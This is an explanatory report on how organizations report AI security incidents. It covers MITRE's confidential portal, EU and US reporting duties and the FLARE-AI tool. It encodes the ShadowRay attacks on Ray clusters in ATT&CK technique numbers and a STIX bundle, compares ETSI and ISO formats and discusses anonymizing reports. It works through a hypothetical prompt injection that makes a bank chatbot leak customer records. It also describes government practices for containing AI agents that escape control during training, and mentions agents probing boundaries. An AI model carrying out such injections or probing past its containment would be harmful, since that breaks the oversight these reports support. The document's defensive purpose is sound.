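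Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, answered doubts about the alliance by pointing to its more than 100 members and saying that hundreds more companies were waiting for approval. He also conceded that some would ask whether sharing was in their own interest. The number of companies waiting to join an alliance for open AI security isn't strong evidence that companies will report their failures, since joining brings publicity and reporting an incident may bring trouble.

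SAFE can't take reports yet. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments. The Linux Foundation took over the alliance from Nvidia that month to give it a neutral home, as Techzine explains in *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*.

The absent companies do support other Linux Foundation work. Techzine names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the backers of Akrites, a foundation initiative that coordinates the repair and disclosure of flaws in critical open-source software. But a company can share a code flaw more easily than an account of its own agent misbehaving.

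In autumn 2026, a company could report an incident in confidence to its sector's center, if it belonged to one, and to the CERT Coordination Center, CISA and its model supplier. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could also use the forum's agreement. SAFE was still a draft, and the AI-ISAC was still being planned. The current status of MITRE's portal was unknown.

### Reports that the law requires

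Some companies also have to report incidents to a government. Sending the same facts to MITRE doesn't fulfill that duty, because each law specifies who must receive the report and by when.

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. A provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

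*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) dates the Article 73 duty to report from 2 August 2026. But a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpones the requirements for high-risk systems themselves to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duty to report therefore starts more than a year before the rules for the systems it covers. A provider of such a system should ask its lawyer or the national authority what it must report in the meantime.

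The second duty, in Article 55, covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the code of practice for these models the EU's most detailed instrument on incident reporting. Companies that sign the code agree to report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The AI Office also receives the reports when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model. The developer of a chatbot may therefore report to a different authority than a bank that rents the underlying model.

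California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act will also apply to large developers from 1 January 2027, and gives them 72 hours to report.

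Most organizations MITRE hopes to hear from fall outside these rules. A bank whose chatbot leaks account details hasn't built a frontier model, and a customer-service chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. The bank's urgent reporting duties come from older laws. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required companies to tell their data protection authority about many leaks of personal data, normally within 72 hours, and financial regulators have their own rules. Those deadlines are the same whether or not AI caused the leak.

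The laws therefore leave a great deal to voluntary channels, including nearly all near misses. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining compulsory reports for a defined set of incidents with voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. A compulsory scheme needs a clear threshold so that companies can tell whether they are breaking the law, but a voluntary one can accept whatever seems instructive.

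In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for handling control incidents during training or evaluation. These are also voluntary, even though one of the steps is to notify the government. ExecutiveGov counts ten practices in five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, and confirm that they have contained the AI agents before letting them resume work.

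Following the practices doesn't satisfy the EU or California rules, and a developer doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them. For reporting, they are useful mainly because they give developers a procedure to follow before the law requires one. Companies that only use AI agents, such as banks, could also adopt the containment check, since they can restart an agent too early as easily as a laboratory can.

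### One company, one incident

Suppose that a European bank discovers a prompt injection that made its chatbot show one customer another customer's records. The bank rents the model from an AI developer, and no journalist knows about the leak. It could decide where to report in this order:

1. Check the legal deadlines on the first day. The bank's lawyers look at data protection and financial rules first, then at the AI Act. They should work from the time the bank became aware of the leak, and not wait for the engineers to settle whether it was an attack or a malfunction.

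2. Tell whoever can stop further harm. That means the model supplier and, if another company wrote the chatbot software, that company too. The supplier's scope matters here: Google's program for reporting AI flaws accepts only three of the four kinds of prompt attack that it defines, and sends content violations elsewhere. If several suppliers have the same weakness, the CERT Coordination Center can help to coordinate them.

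3. Warn the sector. A member of FS-ISAC can send a short warning before it understands every detail, because other banks mostly need to know what to look for in their own logs.

4. Decide whether MITRE would add anything. It would if the attack is new and could work outside banking. The bank should first write to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense to ask whether anyone is processing submissions, what the data sharing agreement says and whether a report is likely to lead to membership. If it gets no answer, it has lost very little.

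5. Consider a public database last. AIID needs a published account, so the bank would have to write one or wait until somebody else did. AVID suits a general weakness that the bank can describe without describing its customers. Publication should wait until the supplier has had a chance to fix the problem.

The order would change with the facts. If the leak is already in the newspapers, secrecy matters much less and the bank may as well correct the public record early. If the bank's own agent broke into another company's system, the bank should contact that company immediately after containing the agent, before filling out any form.

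Reporting to several places means filling in several forms with overlapping questions in different words. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool introduced in the paper of the same name, is an attempt to replace them with a single form. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the case involves such material, the tool does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the material can be a crime.

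The first two answers determine which questions follow. A reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a machine-readable JSON-LD file and suggests recipients based on the affected system. The reporter chooses among these, which can include the developer, security agencies and databases such as AIID and AVID. By default the tool stores nothing on its own servers, so a company can also download the file without sending it to anyone.

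The idea is sensible, but most of the routing didn't work yet when the tool came out. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. MITRE helped develop FLARE-AI, but that doesn't show that MITRE's portal accepts reports from the tool. The bank could still use FLARE-AI to write one master report, then send the relevant parts itself. It couldn't use the tool to meet its legal duties, because FLARE-AI doesn't prepare submissions for particular regulators.

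Sending everyone the same report is also risky, because the supplier may need the exact prompts, while an open database should receive nothing that identifies a customer or lets a reader repeat the attack on a system that hasn't been fixed. The bank should therefore prepare at least two versions and decide who gets each one before sending anything.

All versions should carry the same reference number and list the other recipients. Otherwise a later analyst may mistake four reports of one incident for four incidents. Each version should also include whether the bank has disclosed the incident publicly or plans to. Recipients told the developers of FLARE-AI that they need this information to decide what to handle first, but among the operators of the twelve systems surveyed, only Google and the CERT Coordination Center ask for it.

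If the chatbot's filter had caught the injection, most of the reports on this list would be unnecessary. No customer would have lost privacy, the lawyers would probably find nothing to report, and AIID would have no published account to link to. The supplier and the sector center would still want to know. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part of an exchange like SAFE, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. For now, MITRE's portal is one of the few places a bank can share such a near miss beyond its own industry, if anyone is still reading the submissions.

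## Writing the report and encoding it in ATLAS and STIX

Submitters describe an incident to MITRE in a web form, and the description must then be converted into ATLAS technique numbers and STIX objects. MITRE hasn't said publicly whether submitters, its own analysts or the form's software do the conversion. Submitters should understand it either way, because a report that doesn't explain how the attacker got in can't be given the right technique number.

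### What MITRE asks for

Colter and colleagues consider four kinds of information vital to share: the affected AI artifacts (models, datasets and similar components), the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the organization detected the incident. The form's contents are known only from MITRE's descriptions, which don't list the required fields, and from the FLARE-AI survey's count of 53 fields, 15 of them required.

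A team can still prepare answers under the four headings. The bank whose chatbot leaked a customer's records would give:

- the name and version of the rented model, the system prompt, and the database that the chatbot could search
- what the chatbot is for, and how many customers' records it could reach
- what the attacker typed, what access the attacker already had, and what came back
- what first revealed the leak, and how long after it began

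Other banks could use the last answer soonest. If a customer's complaint revealed the leak and no alarm went off, they learn that their own alarms may miss a similar leak.

Two of the defenses that Colter and colleagues added to ATLAS in 2024 would make the form easier to complete. An AI bill of materials lists the models and other components in a product, so the team can copy the first answer from it. AI telemetry logging, which Intel emphasized, helps with the third and fourth answers by recording who used a model and when.

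Bieringer and colleagues published every question in their taxonomy, so it is useful for checking a draft report. They began by asking experts for a "wish list" in twelve calls in mid-2024. The taxonomy has 18 fields for an incident and 17 for a vulnerability. It divides the model's supply chain into data, weights and code, because a weakness can enter through any of them. Its questions also cover who had access to each component, whether people were using the system as its maker intended, and whether other AI systems might have the same problem.

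One field covers which defenses were in place and whether the attacker got around them. In the sample answer, a team had trained its model to withstand small changes to its input, but the attacker used a different measure of "small". Other organizations can learn much more from that detail than from "we had adversarial training".

Some early reviewers called the taxonomy bureaucratic and said it asked for information a reporter wouldn't know or a company wouldn't want to share. Bieringer and colleagues answer that an organization can use a subset, and they leave open which fields should be mandatory.

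### The ShadowRay attacks

The ShadowRay attacks are a good example to encode because both MITRE and the company that discovered them have described them publicly. They targeted Ray, open-source software that Anyscale maintains for spreading AI work, such as training, across many machines. Ray's Jobs API runs programs for anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard over the network, without checking for authorization.

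In late 2023, researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray to Anyscale. It fixed four of them. It disputed the fifth, the missing authorization, on the grounds that running submitted code is what Ray is for and that users should keep it on a closed network. The flaw received the number CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but also the label "disputed", and many scanning tools ignore disputed entries. Meanwhile, Ray's own deployment guide encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every network connection. (Colter and colleagues wrote that Ray's developers "addressed" the missing authorization along with the other flaws, which could mislead a reader into thinking it was fixed.)

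In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the flaw for about seven months. The earliest trace dated from 5 September 2023, before the researchers disclosed the flaw. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. The attackers submitted jobs that opened reverse shells, in which the victim's machine connects out to the attacker and accepts commands. They copied password hashes, scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack. They also installed cryptocurrency miners on the victims' expensive graphics processors. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool.

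The machines also held credentials for databases, Slack, the payment company Stripe, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Oligo saw in the job history that attackers had successfully run the command that displays the password hashes. For most of the other credentials, Oligo described what attackers could do with them. A report should distinguish exposed credentials from stolen ones, because they call for different warnings.

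The damage estimate shows how the value of equipment at risk can be turned into a loss when a report doesn't keep such distinctions. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost $1 billion. Colter and colleagues described almost $1 billion as the cost to users of hijacked machines and computing time. The slides by Liaghati and Baker estimated the financial impact at over $1 billion.

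Oligo's $1 billion estimate depends on how many machines it covers and for how long, but Oligo doesn't state either. It put the highest cost of renting one machine from Amazon at $858,480 a year, and at that price $1 billion would pay for about 1,165 machines for a full year. The figure may be a fair estimate of what was at risk even if no victim lost that money. A submitter who gives an amount should therefore say what it measures and who calculated it.

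### Assigning technique numbers

MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) records the attacks as campaign C0045 and assigns ten techniques to them. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay (C0045)*, a data file for ATT&CK version 19, lists the same ten technique numbers. The ATT&CK record doesn't give the order of the techniques, so the table puts them in a plausible one.

| Step | What the attackers did | ATT&CK technique |
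|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obtained ready-made tools, including the XMRig miner | T1588.002, Obtain Capabilities: Tool |
| 2 | Submitted jobs to Ray servers exposed to the internet | T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| 3 | Disguised Python code with Base64 encoding | T1027.013, Encrypted/Encoded File |
| 4 | Made each machine send a network query that revealed its address | T1016, System Network Configuration Discovery |
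| 5 | Opened reverse shells with Python | T1059.006, Python |
| 6 | Ran commands through the shells | T1546.004, Unix Shell Configuration Modification |
| 7 | Downloaded a program to gain full control of the machine | T1068, Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |
| 8 | Copied password hashes | T1003.008, /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow |
| 9 | Downloaded the miner onto the victims' machines | T1105, Ingress Tool Transfer |
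| 10 | Mined cryptocurrency on the graphics processors | T1496.001, Compute Hijacking |

All ten steps are ordinary intrusion. A simple test is whether a step would have worked just as well on a cluster used for weather forecasting. These would have, because none required the attackers to fool a model or corrupt its training. The incident still belongs in MITRE's collection because the attackers got in through AI software and took computing power that the AI needed.

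Oligo considered the AI-specific steps possible but didn't report seeing them. With control of a cluster, an attacker could steal a model or infect it during training. If a victim's logs showed someone copying model weights, the submitter could add AML.T0035, the ATLAS technique for collecting AI artifacts. Without such evidence, the report should describe the exposure in words and leave out the technique ID, so that recipients don't count a theft that may never have happened.

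The technique listed for step 6, for example, is a doubtful match. T1546.004 covers attackers who change a shell's configuration files so that their commands run whenever someone opens the shell. The only evidence in the ATT&CK record is that the attackers "executed commands on interactive and reverse shells". T1059.004, which covers running commands in a Unix shell, fits that description better. The attackers may also have changed configuration files, but a reader can't tell from the record. Submitters should write a sentence of evidence beside every technique number, as MITRE does here, so that others can catch mistakes.

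ATLAS has its own public case study of ShadowRay, AML.CS0023. PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, a third-party copy, lists seven steps and seven techniques, with reconnaissance and collection among the attackers' goals. Two MITRE catalogues thus divide the same attacks into different numbers of techniques, seven in ATLAS and ten in the other, so the number of techniques in a report is a poor measure of how sophisticated an attack was.

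### The incident as a STIX bundle

ATT&CK's record covers the whole campaign, but a victim would report only its own incident. The bundle below, an illustration rather than MITRE's own record, describes an attack on an invented biotechnology company and includes two of the ten techniques.

```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000001",
  "objects": [
    {"type": "incident", "spec_version": "2.1",
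     "id": "incident--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000002",
     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "name": "Cryptocurrency miner on a Ray training cluster"},

    {"type": "infrastructure", "spec_version": "2.1",
     "id": "infrastructure--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000003",
     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
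     "name": "Ray training cluster"},

    {"type": "vulnerability", "spec_version": "2.1",
     "id": "vulnerability--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000004",
     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "name": "CVE-2023-48022",
     "external_references": [
       {"source_name": "cve", "external_id": "CVE-2023-48022"}]},

    {"type": "attack-pattern", "spec_version": "2.1",
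     "id": "attack-pattern--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000005",
     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "name": "Exploit Public-Facing Application",
     "external_references": [
       {"source_name": "mitre-attack", "external_id": "T1190"}]},

    {"type": "attack-pattern", "spec_version": "2.1",
     "id": "attack-pattern--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000006",
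     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "name": "Compute Hijacking",
     "external_references": [
       {"source_name": "mitre-attack", "external_id": "T1496.001"}]},

    {"type": "relationship", "spec_version": "2.1",
     "id": "relationship--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000007",
     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
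     "relationship_type": "related-to",
     "source_ref": "incident--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000002",
     "target_ref": "infrastructure--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000003"},

    {"type": "relationship", "spec_version": "2.1",
     "id": "relationship--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000008",
     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "relationship_type": "has",
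     "source_ref": "infrastructure--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000003",
     "target_ref": "vulnerability--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000004"},

    {"type": "relationship", "spec_version": "2.1",
     "id": "relationship--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000009",
     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "relationship_type": "targets",
     "source_ref": "attack-pattern--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000005",
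     "target_ref": "vulnerability--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000004"},

    {"type": "relationship", "spec_version": "2.1",
     "id": "relationship--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000010",
     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "relationship_type": "related-to",
     "source_ref": "incident--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000002",
     "target_ref": "attack-pattern--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000005"},

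    {"type": "relationship", "spec_version": "2.1",
     "id": "relationship--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000011",
     "created": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "modified": "2024-04-02T09:00:00.000Z",
     "relationship_type": "related-to",
     "source_ref": "incident--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000002",
     "target_ref": "attack-pattern--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000006"}
  ]
}
```

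The first five objects are the incident, the cluster, the vulnerability and the two techniques. Each relationship connects two of them by their identifiers. The relationships record that the incident involved the cluster, the cluster had the vulnerability, and one technique targets the vulnerability. Adding the other eight techniques would take eight more technique objects and eight more relationships linking them to the incident.

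The identifiers here are placeholders. In a real bundle, the submitter should reuse the identifiers that MITRE publishes for its techniques. Otherwise, a recipient's software may treat this T1190 as a new technique rather than MITRE's existing one. The same applies to ATLAS techniques, because Colter and colleagues released the ATLAS matrix as a STIX 2.1 bundle that follows ATT&CK's data model.

Linked objects become more useful when attacks recur. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Oligo Security's researchers detected a new campaign against Ray in November 2025 and counted more than 230,000 exposed servers. Oligo traces the earlier campaign to CVE-2023-48022, and the new one exploits the same flaw. Victims of both campaigns could link their reports to the same vulnerability object.

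The bundle has no fields for much of what MITRE asks for. The STIX 2.1 standard calls its incident object a stub. The object has a name, an optional description and the general properties of every STIX object, such as its creation time. It has no field for the date of the attack, the affected users or the means of detection. The standard also defines no relationships specific to incidents, so three of the five relationships above use the vague "related-to".

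A submitter could put everything into the description, but a recipient couldn't then search for, say, all the incidents that a customer complaint revealed. STIX's solution is an extension, a set of extra fields that an organization defines and others can adopt. The biotechnology company's incident object might gain these:

```json
"extensions": {
  "extension-definition--00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000012": {
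    "extension_type": "property-extension",
    "event_kind": "attack",
    "first_activity": "2024-03-04",
    "detected_on": "2024-03-28",
    "detected_by": "Processor use outside scheduled jobs",
    "affected_artifacts": ["Ray 2.6.3", "model in training"],
    "affected_users": "Internal research staff",
    "attacker": "unidentified"
  }
}
```

The bundle would also need an object that defines the extension and identifies its creator. These field names are invented. If each company invents its own, one might write "detected_by" and another "how_found", and software won't treat the two as the same field. MITRE presumably has a common set of fields behind its form, and it has extended STIX before. As dogesec documents, ATLAS stores its tactics as a custom object type, "x-mitre-tactic". But no public document defines the fields of MITRE's incident format, so a company can't prepare a bundle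 in advance and be sure that it will match.

### Attacks without a number and accidents without an attacker

Attackers invent techniques before anyone catalogues them. The entries that Colter and colleagues added to ATLAS in September 2024 include "Publish Hallucinated Entities", in which an attacker finds that a chatbot recommends a software package that doesn't exist, then publishes a malicious package under that name. A company attacked this way a year earlier would have found no entry for the technique.

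When no technique fits, a submitter can first look for a broader one that is still accurate. For example, the theft of a resource other than computing power might fit T1496, Resource Hijacking, but not T1496.001. If no broader technique is accurate, STIX allows a technique object with a name and description but no catalogue number. The submitter can also propose the technique to ATLAS. Using the number of the closest technique is the worst option, because recipients who search for that technique will find an unrelated attack, and those looking for new techniques will miss this one.

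Accidents need a different structure. Suppose the bank's chatbot shows a customer someone else's balance because of a bug in the software that stores recent answers. The bundle would contain the incident and the chatbot, with the bug described in the extension, but it would include no technique. ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogue what attackers do, so any technique number would imply an attacker was involved.

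A report should also distinguish "no attacker" from "attacker unknown". A team that hasn't finished its investigation should choose "attacker unknown". This is easy to correct later, because STIX allows a newer version of an object with the same identifier and a later modification time. If the bank later discovers a prompt injection, it can update the incident and link it to AML.T0051, the ATLAS technique for prompt injection.

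Liaghati and Baker also invited reports of successful red-team exercises, which use attack techniques, often very well documented ones, but aren't meant to cause harm. The "event_kind" field in the example would let a submitter label such a report "exercise". Without such a field, recipients might mistake a company's tests of its own chatbot for a wave of attacks. MITRE's public descriptions don't explain how its format marks accidents or exercises.

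### Whether two people would write the same report

Shared fields are useful only if different people fill them in similarly. Bieringer and colleagues tested their taxonomy for this consistency. Two of them first applied it to 16 incidents and reworded some questions as a result. Then three of them independently labelled five incidents from existing databases.

They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two people share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. Suppose one analyst gives the bank's leak six labels: prompt injection, chatbot, deployed system, confidentiality, privacy harm and financial harm. A second analyst uses the first five but replaces financial harm with reputational harm. They share five of the seven different labels they used, so the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common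 to 1 for identical lists.

The mean in the test was also 0.71, and the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. ChatGPT did worse when the researchers had it label incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, roughly what two people would score if each used seven labels and five of them matched. Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only support human labelling. They don't say which version of ChatGPT they used, so readers can infer little about newer models from this result.

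The test is encouraging but very small. Five incidents are too few to show how agreement varies among prompt injections, stolen models and poisoned data. The three coders had also helped design the taxonomy and knew what each question meant, while a security engineer filling in the form might not. The Jaccard index also doesn't correct for chance agreement. If nearly every incident in a set involves a deployed chatbot, two people can agree on "deployed" and "chatbot" without reading closely.

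The coders' agreement doesn't show that they were right, since all three could have made the same mistake. The test also covered only the taxonomy. There is no comparable public test of MITRE's form or the choice of ATLAS techniques.

The disagreements are probably more informative than the average. The coders differed most on the type of harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which is what a recipient most wants to know. Bieringer and colleagues know of no standard procedure for determining this. A form could instead ask for facts that help a recipient decide, such as which model, dataset and software versions the affected system used.

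### Converting reports to the ETSI and ISO formats

An organization that reports to MITRE may later have to describe the same incident in another format. ETSI published the first two parts of its AI Common Incident Expression, TS 104 158, in March 2026. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) defines a directory entry, not an incident report. The entry helps people find incident databases and standards, and its five required fields are the format version and the resource's type, name, address and contact. MITRE's collection could have such an entry, with an optional note that only members may read the collection.

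ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the incident record. It has 30 fields, eight of them required: the format version, a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Apart from the format version, the fields come from the 29 criteria in OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which is meant to help policymakers understand incidents across countries and industries.

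This origin explains why the record is rather poorly suited to security work. It has fields for the affected industry, the business function and the effect on human rights, but no dedicated field for the attack technique or for how anyone detected the incident. Supporting material is also awkward to include in a confidential report. ETSI wants a location for it, preferably a lasting web address, so a bank would have to link to its own restricted servers.

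ETSI lists a third part, a "Security Container", which may fill these gaps. It is probably also the part based on the taxonomy of Bieringer and colleagues, since Part 2 follows the OECD and doesn't cite that taxonomy.

The schema in Part 2's annex also has errors. It should let software check a record, but it isn't valid JSON. Some lists, for instance, lack commas between their values. The list of AI tasks omits the OECD's "content generation", the obvious choice for many chatbots. The main text allows free wording instead of a listed value, but the schema doesn't. Programmers will have to repair the schema before using it, and may repair it in different ways.

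The ISO/IEC 25870 draft also grew out of the OECD's framework. The OECD presented the framework to the ISO/IEC committee on AI in spring 2025 and asked it to produce an international standard. Garris, the project's editor, describes a working draft in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, slides for NIST's workshop on AI incidents. The draft has 36 data elements in five categories, the largest of which describes the harm. It covers near misses but doesn't specify who should report, to whom or under what circumstances. Garris doesn't say which elements would be mandatory. ISO lists the standard as under development, and Garris gives a target date of 19 October 2027, so these details could change.

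| Format | Fields | Required | Field for the attack technique | Field for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's form | 53 | 15 | Not clear from MITRE's descriptions | Yes, according to Colter and colleagues |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 18 for an incident, 17 for a vulnerability | Undecided | Yes, in the vulnerability record | No |
| ETSI, Part 2 | 30 | 8 | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 25870 draft | 36 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

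Garris says the ISO draft is meant to stay compatible with the OECD framework, so converting between the ETSI and ISO formats should be fairly easy. Some of the draft's additional elements would have no matching field in ETSI's record, but they could go under "additional information".

A MITRE report can be converted to ETSI's format, but it loses structure. The conversion keeps the title, description, product and affected users, but it keeps the technique numbers only as text in a general field and drops the links between objects. Someone also has to assign a severity and a type of harm, and Bieringer and colleagues' coders disagreed most about the type of harm.

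Converting in the other direction is harder, because a report that satisfies all of ETSI's requirements may contain nothing about the attacker or about detection. The person doing the conversion would have to ask the original team for those details, and the team may no longer have the logs.

A developer also couldn't write a reliable converter for MITRE's format without knowing its fields. The ISO standard may help a little. Garris presents it as a way to describe the AI system and the harm, complementing the frameworks his group has analyzed, which include ATLAS. An ISO report on ShadowRay could describe the cluster and the losses, and refer to an ATLAS or ATT&CK record for the attackers' steps.

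Until then, an organization should keep one internal record that meets every format's requirements. For ShadowRay, that means adding a severity and a type of harm to the STIX bundle, though MITRE's published descriptions mention neither. It also means keeping the technique numbers and the detection method, though ETSI's form has no field for them.

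## Anonymizing reports and passing them to other organizations

MITRE has to hide who sent a report while keeping enough detail for other organizations to protect themselves. Liaghati and Baker wrote in their slides that MITRE can anonymize the data for the trusted community, and that dashboards can show trends across many incidents.

The word "can" leaves open whether MITRE anonymizes every report before passing it on. MITRE was firmer in its announcement, promising the trusted community "protected and anonymized data". Liaghati also told IT Brew that MITRE sanitizes and anonymizes the incidents it receives. (Sanitizing usually means removing secrets such as passwords and customer records, while anonymizing means removing whatever identifies the victim.) None of these descriptions covers how MITRE removes this information or who checks the result.

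### The agreement, the database and the dashboard

Anonymization hides the submitter from other recipients but not from MITRE, which holds the original in its protected database. The data sharing agreement therefore has to protect the original as well as the version that MITRE passes on. MITRE's public descriptions don't include the terms, so a company should get answers to a few questions before signing:

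- Who at MITRE can read the original, and how long does MITRE keep it?
- Can the submitter check the anonymized version, or withdraw the report, before anyone else sees it?
- May recipients forward it to their suppliers or to a government agency?
- What will MITRE do if a court demands the original?

MITRE does a lot of work for the US government, so it matters whether government agencies can receive the reports. The Center's members are all non-governmental, but the trusted community is a separate group, and MITRE's announcement does not rule out sharing reports with agencies.

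The 2024 slides showed only a notional dashboard, so they aren't evidence that receivers ever had a working one. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter described the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, which lets people explore and query the ATLAS knowledge base interactively, but it isn't the promised view of confidential incidents. They didn't mention an incident dashboard.

A working dashboard would also need its own protections, because totals can identify a victim. A chart showing one prompt injection at an Australian bank reveals nearly as much as the report behind it. If the count for hospitals rises from three to four the week after a hospital's chatbot goes offline, readers can also guess which hospital was attacked. MITRE could, for example, hide every figure below five and update the charts only once a quarter, but with few reports, the charts would then be mostly blank.

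### Why removing the name may not hide the victim

Even a few words in an anonymized report can help identify the victim if a reader assumes that it is one of the research participants. Cunningham and Dotter named sixteen participants, five of which are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered.

| Description of the victim | Candidates among the sixteen |
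|---|---|
| A bank | 5 |
| A bank based in the UK | 2 (Lloyds and Standard Chartered) |
| An Australian bank | 1 (National Australia Bank) |
| A hospital operator | 1 (HCA Healthcare) |

A reader who is one of the candidates can narrow the list further by ruling itself out. If Lloyds received a report about a UK bank and knew that it wasn't the victim, only Standard Chartered would be left. So when there are only two candidates, anonymizing the report doesn't hide the victim from the other one, and a close competitor may be the company a victim least wants to tell.

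But readers may be wrong to assume that a report came from a participant, because outsiders can submit incidents too. "An Australian bank" could mean any bank in Australia, so there may be many more candidates than the table suggests. This helps hide the source only if outsiders do submit reports and readers know it. Otherwise, readers will probably think of the participants first, and may suspect National Australia Bank of a leak that happened at another bank.

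The number of participants that a description fits also changes over time. MITRE's list of October 2024 included three banks, and only Standard Chartered was based in the UK. The phrase "a UK bank" would have fitted one participant at the launch and two in 2026, so MITRE can't approve such a phrase once and reuse it indefinitely.

Readers can also combine the report with public information, and clues that each fit dozens of companies may together fit only one. The date in the report may match an outage that customers complained about online. The company may have announced which model its chatbot uses, or named it in a job advertisement.

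The evidence often identifies the organization more clearly than the description does. A system prompt may begin with the bank's name, and a tool call may contain an internal web address. Someone has to replace these details by hand or with software, and doing so carelessly can spoil the evidence, because some attacks depend on exact wording. MITRE would need to mark every edit and ideally check that the edited attack still works.

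A STIX object can also reveal its source, because it can carry a link to the organization that created it, a creation time and a permanent identifier. If a bank used the same identifier or reference number in a report that later became public, anyone could match the two reports. MITRE would have to issue new identifiers. It would also have to keep a private table linking the new identifiers to the old ones so that it could still process corrections from the bank, and that table would be among the most sensitive files in the database.

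Before agreeing to release an anonymized report, a submitter can quickly test it by asking a colleague who knows nothing about the incident to read it and name the company using a search engine. If the colleague succeeds within an hour, a competitor could too.

### What receivers lose with each detail

The details that identify a victim are often the ones that make a warning useful, so removing more of them can weaken the warning. The compromises in this table are suggestions, not MITRE's rules.

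| Detail removed | How it could identify the victim | What a receiver loses | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Only one participant may belong to it | Whether attackers are targeting similar companies | "A company holding sensitive customer records" |
| Model and version | The victim may have announced that it uses the model | Whether its own system has the weakness | Name the model, and give the version only if it matters |
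| Supplier | A small supplier may have few customers | Whom to ask for a repair | Tell the supplier privately, with the victim's consent |
| Date | It may match an outage or a news story | Which logs to search | Give the month or quarter |

The more organizations share a detail, the less it reveals about which one was attacked. A report on the ShadowRay attacks can name Ray and give the vulnerability number without doing much to identify a victim, because so many exposed servers run Ray. The report needs those details, since "attackers are running jobs on AI clusters" doesn't tell an engineer which machines to check. But the name of a model that one bank built for itself identifies the bank and doesn't help anyone else, so MITRE can delete it without making the report less useful.

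This suggests cutting the description of the company first and keeping technical details where possible. Liaghati and Baker seem to have meant something similar when they described the data as "appropriately sanitized and technically focused".

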